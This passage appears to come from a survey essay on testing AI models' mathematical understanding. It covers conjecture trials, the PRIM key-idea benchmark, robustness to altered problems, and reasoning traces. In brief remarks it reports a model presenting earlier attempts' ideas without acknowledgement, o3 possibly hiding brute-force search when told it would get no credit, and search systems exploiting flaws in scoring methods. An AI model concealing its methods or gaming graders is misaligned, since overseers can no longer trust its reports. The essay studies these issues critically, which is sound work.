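Bloom selected difficult problems, so his benchmark can't show how models do on ordinary conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled from OpenConjecture, their dataset of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, then ran OpenAI models on the conjectures in up to three passes. Each later pass included only the conjectures that were still unresolved.

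| Pass | Model | Material supplied | Conjectures | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The full paper and web search | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Relevant extracts and the first attempt | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Relevant extracts and both attempts | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. If all of these are right, they resolve 125 of the 200 conjectures. The median cost was less than $2 per conjecture in each pass. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed.

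No expert has checked these results, and a model may overlook the same error twice. On the second First Proof batch, a fresh reviewer in the Ansatz project rejected 20 of 206 selected results that the system's own reviewer had accepted. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

Many of the successes were easy. The reviewing model classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as off the shelf, meaning that a specialist would try them at once, and the rest as standard constructions. The off-the-shelf examples fit the first method on Gowers's list. Five of the six from the third pass were harder and involved some non-obvious choice in the construction.

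Some counterexamples relied on loose wording. For example, every finite graph with at least two vertices has two vertices with the same number of neighbours. If an author forgets to write "at least two vertices", a graph with a single vertex is a valid but uninformative counterexample. One model offered a single-vertex graph, and another counterexample was the trivial group, which has only one element, even though the prompts told the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

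Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that later preprints had already settled, and a model with web search could find those preprints. Three of these nine proofs still included an independent argument. Authors also sometimes publish conjectures they haven't tried very hard to prove. A model could therefore resolve a large share of this sample and still solve only 3% of Bloom's problems.

The share of conjectures resolved fell from 41% in the first pass to 22% in the second and 18% in the third, even though the last pass used the strongest model. Earlier passes had already resolved the easier conjectures, and the material supplied had also changed, so these rates can't be used to compare the models.

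They also can't show how much the earlier attempts helped. In 7 of the 11 proofs from the third pass, GPT-6 Astra Pro built on the earlier attempts without acknowledging them. It might have found the same proofs from scratch, or the earlier attempts may have supplied the decisive step. A fair comparison would give both GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro all 92 remaining conjectures twice, once with the earlier attempts and once without.

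### What success without human help leaves open

A well-run trial rules out several explanations for a success. If the organisers start the system and nobody intervenes, no mathematician can give it a hint halfway through or pick the best of twenty drafts. The model also can't recite a solution that nobody has published. But it may still search extensively within its single run, use code or combine published results. Three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch had web search, and the agent in FrontierMath Erdős could run computer algebra and delegate work to other agents.

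Token counts from First Proof's second batch give some idea of how much a system searched. On each of the five problems it solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced only about 30,000 to 60,000 tokens, including its reasoning. If exploring one idea takes 10,000 tokens, it had room for only three to six ideas per problem. This suggests that the model had good judgement or used familiar methods, unless OpenAI's software did further work that the token count leaves out.

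ProofCouncil also passed Problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not pass on its own. It produced 4.9 million tokens on Problem 3 and 1.6 million on Problem 5, the latter about 40 times as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had used on the same problem. The most original proof in the batch therefore came from a run long enough for extensive search. ProofCouncil may have needed that search to find the idea, or may have found the idea early and spent most of the tokens checking it.

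Repeated successes are more informative than a single one. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. So its success on these problems didn't depend on happening to find one particular idea. But even the cheapest of these ten runs cost $47 and took five hours, which left plenty of time to try ideas that didn't work.

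## Testing whether the model finds the key idea

In all these trials, graders marked the model's finished solution. But a model can reach a correct solution by seeing early the key idea that makes the problem solvable, by coming across it after hours of calculation, or without ever noticing it. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the model for the key idea separately from the solution.

In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called PRIM to test whether a model finds the key idea. They call this idea a "mathematical primitive" and require it to be specific to the problem. "Use induction" doesn't count unless the model also identifies the property of the problem that makes induction work.

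### Four tasks on one puzzle

A small puzzle shows how PRIM works. The numbers 1 to 6 are on a board. Each move replaces any two numbers on the board, a and b, with the single number ab + a + b. After five moves, one number is left. What is it?

The key idea is that ab + a + b is one less than (a + 1)(b + 1). If we add one to every number on the board, each move replaces two of the new numbers with their product, so the product of them all never changes. It starts as 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 = 5,040, so the last number on the board is 5,039.

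| Task | The model receives | The model must give | A way to fail on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The puzzle | The key idea | "Look for something that stays the same" |
| Generation | The puzzle | The answer | A slip in the arithmetic |
| Digestion | The puzzle and a full solution | The key idea | Repeating the calculation without saying what stays the same |
| Execution | The puzzle and the key idea | The answer | Answering 5,040 |

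A model can pass generation without finding the key idea, because the answer takes only five moves. It can combine 1 and 2 to get 5, then bring in 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn to get 23, 119, 719 and 5,039. A model can also pass discovery but fail generation because it forgets to subtract one.

PRIM's own questions are much harder. One asks for the group of symmetries of the number system generated by √2, √3 and the square root of (2 + √2)(3 + √3). The reference idea is, roughly, to track what happens to the last root when √2 or √3 changes sign. The solver then finds how many times each resulting symmetry must be repeated to return to the start, and whether the order in which the symmetries are applied changes the result.

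### How PRIM scores an idea

Xing and colleagues sampled 200 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of expert-level questions with short answers. GPT-5.4 drafted a reference idea from each question's solution. Three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the drafts and rejected 18 questions, leaving 182.

The grader, also GPT-5.4, gives each idea three marks. V is 0 for generic advice, a bare technique name or pure calculation, and 1 for anything more substantial. G is 1, ½ or 0, depending on how well the answer identifies the essential idea. M, on the same scale, is for explaining how the idea leads to a solution. The score is

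V × G × (0.6 + 0.4 × M)

and the idea counts as correct if it scores at least 0.8. An answer therefore needs full marks for G and at least half marks for M. For the puzzle, "the order of the moves doesn't matter" is true but is only part of the idea, so with half marks for G it can score at most 0.5. "Adding one to every number turns each move into multiplication" deserves full marks for G, but it scores 0.6 or 0.8 depending on whether the grader finds half an explanation in it. Human judges who hadn't seen the grader's verdicts agreed with 191 out of 200 of them.

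### Finding the idea and finding the answer

Xing and colleagues tested 12 models. These five show the range, in percentages of the 182 problems:

| Model | Discovery | Generation | Digestion | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 67 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59 | 51 | 98 | 72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25 | 53 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 26 | 71 | 56 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 6 | 18 | 65 | 43 |

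GPT-5.4 stated the key idea more often than it found the answer. When it had the idea but failed to solve the problem, it usually lacked a technical fact, made an algebraic slip or missed a special case. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, solved 53% of the problems but stated the idea for only 25%. Its solve rate is close to GPT-5.4-mini's, so the two would score about equally on a benchmark that graded only answers.

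Xing and colleagues call Qwen's pattern "grind-first". They looked at problems that Qwen3.6-27B had solved after failing to state the idea. In many of them, the model first tried to do without the idea, which appeared about a quarter of the way through the reasoning trace. In most of the others, the idea was there from the start, and it was rarely missing. These findings assume that the trace accurately records how the model worked, which is uncertain. For 22 of PRIM's problems, the idea is a particular object, such as a construction or a quantity that never changes. Qwen3.6-27B identified none of these 22 objects in the discovery task but solved 10 of the problems.

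A solver can understand a problem even if the key idea comes only after some calculation. Someone who starts calculating on the puzzle gets 5, 23 and 119, may notice that each is one less than a factorial (6, 24 and 120), and can then work out why. Mathematicians often work this way, and insight may be a kind of search, as Newell and Simon suspected. A low discovery score therefore shows a lack of foresight, which is only one part of understanding. It would also help to know what the model does after the idea appears, because a model that drops the calculation and finishes in a few lines has understood more than one that keeps calculating.

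A high discovery score also may not show that a model can identify the key idea before solving the problem. The models had up to 120,000 tokens per problem and ran at high reasoning effort where that setting was available, so GPT-5.4 could have solved a problem in its hidden reasoning and then described the idea. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, avoided this by switching off extended reasoning before asking Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 for the ideas behind competition problems. Both models mostly gave vague hints and missed the central techniques. These models are old, but testing GPT-5.4 with the same restriction would show how much of its 82% score depends on solving the problem first.

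### What happens when the model gets the idea

Adding the reference idea to the prompt raised the share of problems solved by 18 to 30 percentage points for all 12 models. Xing and colleagues compared the reference idea with other kinds of help for three models. GPT-5.4 wrote a plan of three to six steps for each problem and, separately, a statement of the key idea, both without seeing the solution.

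| Model | No help | Its own idea | GPT-5.4's plan | GPT-5.4's idea | Reference idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51% | 49% | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 45% | 46% | 54% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53% | 41% | 56% | 65% | 79% |

The plan helped less than the idea from the same model, but for GPT-5.4-mini the difference is only six problems out of 182. That is too few to support the claim that ideas are "vastly more effective" than plans.

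The reference ideas added another 8 to 14 points, perhaps because they were right more often. But people and GPT-5.4 had prepared these ideas with access to the solutions, so the ideas may also have contained more help. The researchers searched for leaked answers and removed them from four ideas. An idea can still guide a model past the hard part without containing the answer, and the one about √2 and √3 is close to being a plan.

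Asking a model to state its own idea before solving the problem usually didn't help. For 11 of the 12 models, the effect ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. The other model, GPT-5.4, gained 7 points. A likely reason is that GPT-5.4's ideas are usually right, while a weaker model commits to a wrong idea that it might have abandoned if it had been free to explore.

### How much failed discovery explains

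In 84% of failures to solve a problem, the model had also failed to state the key idea, and Xing and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck in mathematical reasoning. But the 84% pools all 12 models, and the weak ones account for most of the failures. The conclusion does not hold for GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, which had missed the idea in only 15 of the 60 problems it failed to solve.

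Giving the model the reference idea often wasn't enough. The 84% consists of 35% in which the model then solved the problem and 49% in which it still failed, so finding the idea can't have been the only obstacle in the 49%.

Missing the key idea doesn't predict failure very well either. Qwen3.6-27B missed it on 83% of the problems it failed, but also on 69% of those it solved. If a model can rarely state the idea in advance, it will have missed the idea in most of its failures, whatever caused them.

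Luck affects these categories too, because each task gives only one result per problem. Suppose a model solves certain problems half the time, with or without the idea. When it fails without the idea, it will still succeed half the time with it, and PRIM will count those failures as cases where only the idea was missing. The overall gains of 18 to 30 points don't have this flaw, because they also count problems that the model solved without the idea and failed with it, so they are the study's best evidence that finding the idea matters.

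A training experiment suggests that solving a problem and stating its key idea are partly separate skills. Xing and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to write solutions, guided by a copy of itself that could see the key ideas. The trained model solved 44% of PRIM's problems without help, up from 38%, but its discovery score rose only from 13% to 14%. Training the model directly to state ideas instead made it worse at both tasks.

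### GPT-5.4 as author and grader, and the problem of recall

GPT-5.4 drafted the reference ideas, graded the answers and took the test. In the digestion task, it had to extract an idea from a solution, almost exactly as it had done to draft the references, so its score of 100% is weak evidence of its ability. Related models may also benefit in the discovery task if they describe ideas similarly. OpenAI's models scored higher on discovery than Qwen models with similar success at solving problems, which could reflect this bias or a real difference.

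The researchers looked for valid ideas that the grader had wrongly rejected because they differed from the reference. They found one in a sample of 100 rejected ideas from all the models and one among GPT-5.4's 32 rejected ideas, so there is little sign of unfair marking. Having another company's model draft the references and grade the answers would be a stronger check, especially on borderline cases like the 0.6 or 0.8 above.

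A model may also recall the correct idea from memory, since Humanity's Last Exam is public. The same is true of the puzzle about ab + a + b, because versions of it are common in competition training. PRIM can't distinguish a recalled idea from a new one, so it needs to be paired with a test on fresh problems.

### Separating discovery from execution on fresh problems

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) used 35 problems from 2026 olympiads and selection tests and 22 from an older benchmark, and required full proofs. Each model attempted every problem three times with a solution sketch of at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of its 171 proofs within the first 200,000 tokens. For this model, finding the approach was most of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra computation to turn the sketch into a proof.

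The researchers also used these results to predict how the models would do without a sketch. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the approach in each block of computation. Once it has the approach, it finishes the proof in the same block 40% of the time, and by the end of the next block 90% of the time. One attempt lasting two blocks then succeeds with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 12.6%

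Two separate one-block attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, have a 7.8% chance of producing at least one success. If the model always finished the proof at once, the two short attempts and the single long one would both give 19%. Comparing long attempts with short ones can therefore show whether execution is limiting a model's success, without anyone having to judge a stated idea.

For the GPT models, a formula that assumed immediate execution worked about as well as one that allowed for delays. For Claude Opus 4.8, allowing for delays reduced the typical error in predicting the longest attempts from 7.2 to 2.9 solved runs out of 171. This supports PRIM's distinction between discovery and execution, and again shows that the balance between them depends on the model.

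Smaller or older models can fail even with a great deal of help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave six models a roadmap of intermediate results for each of 354 problems. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could work out every intermediate result separately but never solved the whole problem, even with the roadmap and all those results in the prompt. Removing apparent grading errors lowers the range to 24% to 37%. The researchers had selected problems on which a small model showed this kind of gap, so the percentages don't apply to mathematics in general. The roadmaps also left out the final step of combining the results, which may have needed an idea of its own.

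Unlike PRIM, this study uses roadmaps from other problems as a control. On 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, the right roadmap led to 17 solutions and a roadmap from another problem led to 5. The roadmap's content clearly mattered, not just the extra text.

### Insight and exhaustive search in brainteasers

Another way to test for the key idea is to look for signs of it in the finished solution. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tried this on 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from the website Braingle. They called a solution brute force if it searched the possibilities exhaustively, often with code or calculations no person could manage, and creative if it used a pattern or a new way of seeing the problem to avoid that work. They used OpenAI's o3 model to class each solution as brute force or not.

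In one puzzle, the conditions imply that Sue's money is 7/5 of Sandy's, and moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. Neither has more than a million dollars. Without special instructions, o3 worked out the ratio and then relied on checking possible amounts, of which there are 142,857. When told to avoid brute force, it wrote Sue's amount as a first digit, d, followed by the remaining digits, R. For six-digit amounts, Sue then has 100,000d + R and Sandy has 10R + d, and the ratio gives 65R = 499,993d. Since 65 is a multiple of 5 and 499,993 isn't, d must be 5. So R is 38,461, Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

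With a standard prompt, o3 used brute force on 13% of the mathematical puzzles, about as often as the human solutions on the website. DeepSeek-V3 used it on 41%. Telling o3 that brute force would get no credit reduced its rate to 6%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. So o3 seems to have used brute force on at least some puzzles where it could have found a better method.

Hints changed accuracy on the mathematical puzzles by between −2 and +6 points, much less than the reference ideas did in PRIM. On the logical puzzles, o3's use of brute force fell from 18% with the standard prompt to 6% with both a hint and the warning, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%.

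These results are for models from 2025. The grader will mistake search for insight if a model searches through thousands of cases in its hidden reasoning and then writes out a neat derivation. The warning may have led o3 to hide some of its searching, and o3 also graded its own solutions.

### Inventing new concepts

All these tests start with a problem that someone has already stated and an idea that someone already knows. Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that solving problems is only one of at least four ways mathematicians create new concepts. They also turn an existing practice into an object of study, as Alan Turing did when he based his machine on a clerk following rules. They connect distant fields, and they borrow from science, as when Kolmogorov and Sinai adapted the physical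 concept of entropy to classify abstract systems that change over time.

Even problem solving has two forms in this account. In one, the solver looks for a kind of object that the problem specifies, such as a counterexample. In the other, the solver needs a new kind of object. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula with roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but some of these equations can be solved with roots, and no list of examples could explain which. Galois explained it by assigning each equation a group of permutations of its solutions. The answer to PRIM's question about √2 and √3 is such a group, so a model can answer it perfectly by using a concept that Galois had to invent.

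Gangloff suspects that current models can't invent such concepts, however long they search, because they recombine what they have learned. The main evidence is that, as of August 2026, nearly all the major results of self-directed AI systems were examples or constructions. Most of OpenAI's October results were not counterexamples, so the pattern is weaker than it looked. But people had posed those problems, and proving a theorem that has already been stated may not require a new concept.

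Gangloff admits that the claim is a bet, and it would be wrong if an AI system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful. He expects a real new concept to be short and widely reused, while a new counterexample is usually long and useful only once. By this standard, it is too early to judge the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows yet which ideas people will take from its 17 million lines.

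*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) also treats the question as open. It cites an experiment in which GPT-2, after training on ordinary language, couldn't form the concept of zero by itself but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence about current models.

A test of concept-making has no reference idea to compare with, so it can't work like PRIM. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts as well as prove theorems, and studies ways to automatically score how interesting they are. The scoring method would have to be very good, since a system that searches for high scores will also find the method's flaws, as AlphaEvolve did.

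## Testing whether the solution survives changes to the problem

A model can produce the key idea of a solution without being able to identify when that idea applies. Someone who understands the solution can say which conditions it needs, notice when one is missing, and adapt the argument to a new case. Experimenters can test for these abilities by changing the problem and prompting the model again.

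### Five changes to one puzzle

Thirty-seven players enter a tournament. Each match has one winner and one loser, and the loser is eliminated. Finding the champion takes 36 matches, however the players are paired, because each match eliminates exactly one player and 36 players have to be eliminated.

| Change | New version | Answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A museum picks the best of 37 paintings by repeatedly comparing two and discarding one. | 36 | The model relied on familiar wording. |
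| New numbers | There are 1,000 players. | 999 | The model recalled the old answer or slipped in its arithmetic. |
| Irrelevant addition | Five of the players are left-handed. | 36 | The model tries to use every number it reads. |
| Altered condition | Players go home only after a second defeat. | 72 or 73 | The model doesn't know that its solution needs one departure per match. |
| New problem, same idea | How many breaks does it take to snap a 6-by-8 chocolate bar into single squares, one piece at a time? | 47 | The model can use the idea only for tournaments. |

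In the altered version, 36 players must lose twice and the champion can lose once or not at all. Each match produces one defeat, so there are 72 or 73 matches. In the chocolate problem, each break adds one piece, and one piece has to become 48.

The experimenter could also delete the rule about when players go home. The question then has no definite answer, and a model that still answers 36 has filled in the rule from memory. Other hints of the rule have to go too, because a word like "knockout" would make 36 a reasonable answer.

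A model can solve the original problem without the key idea by adding up the matches in each round: 18, 9, 5, 2, 1 and 1. Changing the number of players won't reveal this, because the same method works for 1,000. The version where players leave after two defeats is a better test, because the number who leave in each round depends on the results.

### Measuring the drop

The usual measure is the drop in accuracy, which is the share of original problems the model solves minus the share of changed problems it solves. A model that solves 90% of the original problems and 70% of the changed ones has a drop of 20 percentage points. If a change makes a problem unsolvable, the correct response is to say so.

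A drop in accuracy on the changed problems is evidence of poor understanding only if they are no harder than the originals. To check this, the experimenter can give both sets to people, or to another model that can't have seen either. If accuracy falls by 20 points for the model being tested and by 15 for the comparison group, extra difficulty probably explains most of the tested model's drop.

The model also needs the same number of attempts and the same tools for both sets. A short program can solve the Game of 24, a number puzzle like Zhou and Li's, by trying every combination. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) therefore told models not to write code. They also had to switch off ChatGPT's code tool because the instruction wasn't enough.

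A model's solution can also look fragile by chance. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026) asks entrants to predict from a model's internal workings whether its correct answers will survive changes to the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers label the answers. They take problems that a model always solves, apply up to seven kinds of change, and use the largest drop in success rate. A drop of at most 10 points counts as robust, and one of at least 25 points as spurious. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% on every version, and it attempts each of the seven changed versions ten times. About 40% of the time, at least one version will show a drop of 25 points or more by chance.

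### Nine tests for each problem

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks a model nine follow-up questions about each problem and counts the problem as mastered only if the model passes all nine. Five of the questions resemble the changes above: a paraphrase, new numbers, an irrelevant condition, a missing condition, and a similar problem that needs the same strategy. The other four scramble the words within each clause, redefine a piece of knowledge such as the formula for a triangle's area, ask about an intermediate step, and hide a number that the model must work out from the answer.

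GPT-4 solved 75.8% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark but mastered only 39.3%. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, its score fell from 95.4% to 67.1%. It also fell, from 80.7% to 36.4%, on school exam questions that the researchers had collected and that were not in the models' training data, so contamination can't fully explain the drop. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks overestimate models' mathematical abilities by 30% to 40%.

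Much of this gap could come from the rule that a model must pass all nine tests. A model that passes each test 95% of the time, independently, will pass all nine only 63% of the time. Some of the gap could also come from errors in the reference answers, which language models wrote along with the questions. Human reviewers found between 1% and 5% of the reference answers wrong in each of the four tests they checked. If those errors are independent, about 13% of problems have at least one wrong reference answer, and even a perfect solver could fail them.

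The scoring of the scrambled and incomplete versions is also flawed, because Liu and colleagues expect the reply "unsolvable" but accept anything except the original answer. A weak model can therefore pass by making a mistake, and a strong one can fail because it worked out what the scrambled words meant. GPT-4 did worse on these two tests than the much weaker Llama2-13B, relative to the problems each had solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong models turn unsolvable problems into solvable ones out of habit, but the scoring could also explain this result. GPT-4's trouble with redefined formulas is better evidence of rigid knowledge, because that test has a definite right answer.

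### From GSM-Symbolic to the models of 2026

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), tested 25 models that are now long out of date. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

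Irrelevant information lowered scores far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions with such additions, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

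Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the new names and numbers and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions were also harder because they contained larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. They did not retest the problems with irrelevant facts added, where the drops were too large to be due to chance. But some of the wrong answers to those problems may be bad guesses about what the questioner meant, since word problems seldom mention a fact for no reason.

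Superficial changes to easy questions affect newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems, and reports that changes of format and wording have little effect on the stronger models. Running code doesn't seem to explain this stability. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was no more robust to new names and numbers when it could run code repeatedly than when it reasoned without code. However, the test questions were public before the model's training ended, so it may have seen them.

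Harder problems still produce some large drops. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from olympiad-level mathematics. GPT-5.2 always solved one problem as written but solved a reworded version only 60% of the time. Typing errors in another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that drops occur, so they don't show the average drop. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, the drop from 60% to 30% could easily be luck. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

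Small models have more trouble with altered conditions. Ishraq and colleagues found that in seven olympiad problems from the competition, adding a contradictory premise hurt performance most, while superficial changes rarely mattered. They then gave two small models competition problems with a contradiction inserted. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B used up its token allowance in 79% of its attempts.

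Larger models can detect missing conditions, at least when searching for counterexamples. The single-vertex graph in Jenne and colleagues' trial didn't help the conjecture's author, but it showed that the model had checked what the statement actually required.

### Stating a concept and using it

A model might explain that each match removes one player and still answer 36 when players are eliminated only after two defeats. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues studied this gap between stating a concept and using it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, which well-chosen questions can rule out. A model may misunderstand in ways that no examiner anticipated.

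The Potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The Potemkin rate was 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. It was 0.55 for classifying examples, but the models misclassified only about 27% of them, because the researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1.

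In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. Consistency varied greatly even among models of that period. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier work about 32% of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2%.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but testing people on the same tasks would be more convincing, because students often recite definitions they can't apply. The researchers also tried a stricter standard, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models meeting it did only modestly better on further questions.

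### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

With puzzles, researchers can change only the size of a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the same short method works for any n. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 increasingly large versions of this and three other puzzles.

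Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about swapping checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

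One of three objections in Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, was that the models ran out of room to write the moves. This doesn't explain the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggests that the models chose to cut long answers short. In some outputs the models did write that they were doing this, but other outputs contained errors. *BeyondBench*, a benchmark published later in 2025, documents a seven-disk attempt in which the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of 127 and continued for another 40 steps.

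The second objection was correct. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross if the boat holds only three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, confirms that some versions had no solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

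Lawsen's third point was that writing out every move tests a model's ability to produce a long output more than its reasoning. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they did very well, although he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The models could therefore produce the method without listing all 32,767 moves. Their success is weak evidence that they understood the method, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

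A small error rate on each move can also look like a sudden collapse as the solution gets longer. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without an error in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%. This fits the finding that supplying the method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method can still make mistakes in carrying it out. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

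A better test would change a rule and ask for a program. Suppose the pegs stand in a row and a disk can move only to a neighbouring peg. Moving a stack of n disks from one end to the other now needs 3ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 26 moves instead of 7. The textbook program breaks the new rule, so a model that only recites it will fail. Asking for a few lines of code instead of hundreds of moves also makes it less likely that careless slips will be mistaken for a lack of understanding.

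### Changing a research result

For a research result, experts can write the changed versions of the problem. They can ask for a generalisation, the weakest conditions under which the argument works, and a case in which it must fail. For the Jacobian counterexample, a new map in four variables would be a generalisation.

To test the conditions, an expert could ask whether the counterexample needs complex numbers. It works with real numbers or fractions alone, because the coefficients in Alpöge's formula are whole numbers and the three points it sends to the same place have fractions as coordinates.

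The expert could test a case where the counterexample must fail by asking what happens in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. With any odd prime, the determinant −2 is still nonzero and the three points are still different. With the prime 2, the determinant becomes zero and coordinates such as 13/2 are undefined, so the counterexample fails.

A model can answer both of these questions by recalculating, without knowing why the map exists. Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, so a harder question would be what someone needs to check before replacing the quadratic with a cubic. A good answer would single out the step where polynomial formulas describe all the remaining pairs, because this works by luck in the original and may not work with a cubic.

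As in First Proof, the experts should keep the questions unpublished and grade the answers blind. They also need to know the answers, so "Find a counterexample in two variables" would be a poor question because nobody knows whether one exists. Štefánik and colleagues have already tested expert-written changes to olympiad problems. In one example, edits that exploited mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions without changing the answer lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 70% to 20%.

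A model may solve an unseen variant through a fresh search that makes no use of the original solution. To check, the experimenter can give the variants to new copies of the model, half with the original solution in the prompt and half without, all on equal budgets. If the copies succeed 80% of the time with the solution and 10% without it, they are adapting the idea they were given. If the rates are 80% and 75%, the model can mostly solve the variants from scratch, so the test provides little evidence about whether it understood the original solution.

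## Evidence from written reasoning and from inside the model

All the tests described so far evaluate a model by its answers. Researchers can also study how the model reached an answer by reading its reasoning trace or examining its internal calculations.

### What a trace could reveal

Three traces for the knockout tournament with 37 players could all end with the correct answer of 36 matches. The first begins with the observation that every match eliminates one player. In the second, the model adds up the rounds, notices that the total is one less than the number of players, and then works out why. The third opens with "the answer to this classic puzzle is 36" and adds an explanation. If these traces are accurate, the first model started from the key idea, the second found it through calculation, and the third recalled the answer before justifying it.

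On a research problem, a reader could also count the approaches the model dropped and look at why it dropped them. A model shows some judgement if it abandons an approach because that approach would also prove something false, but it may only be working through a list if it writes one sentence about each of fifty techniques.

The trace behind the unit distance proof would be useful evidence, but OpenAI released only a "rewritten summary" of it, which two human experts produced with another OpenAI model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A summary will probably leave out many false starts, which readers need to estimate how much the model searched. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw traces private. Recent models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less to read.

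### Hints that the trace leaves out

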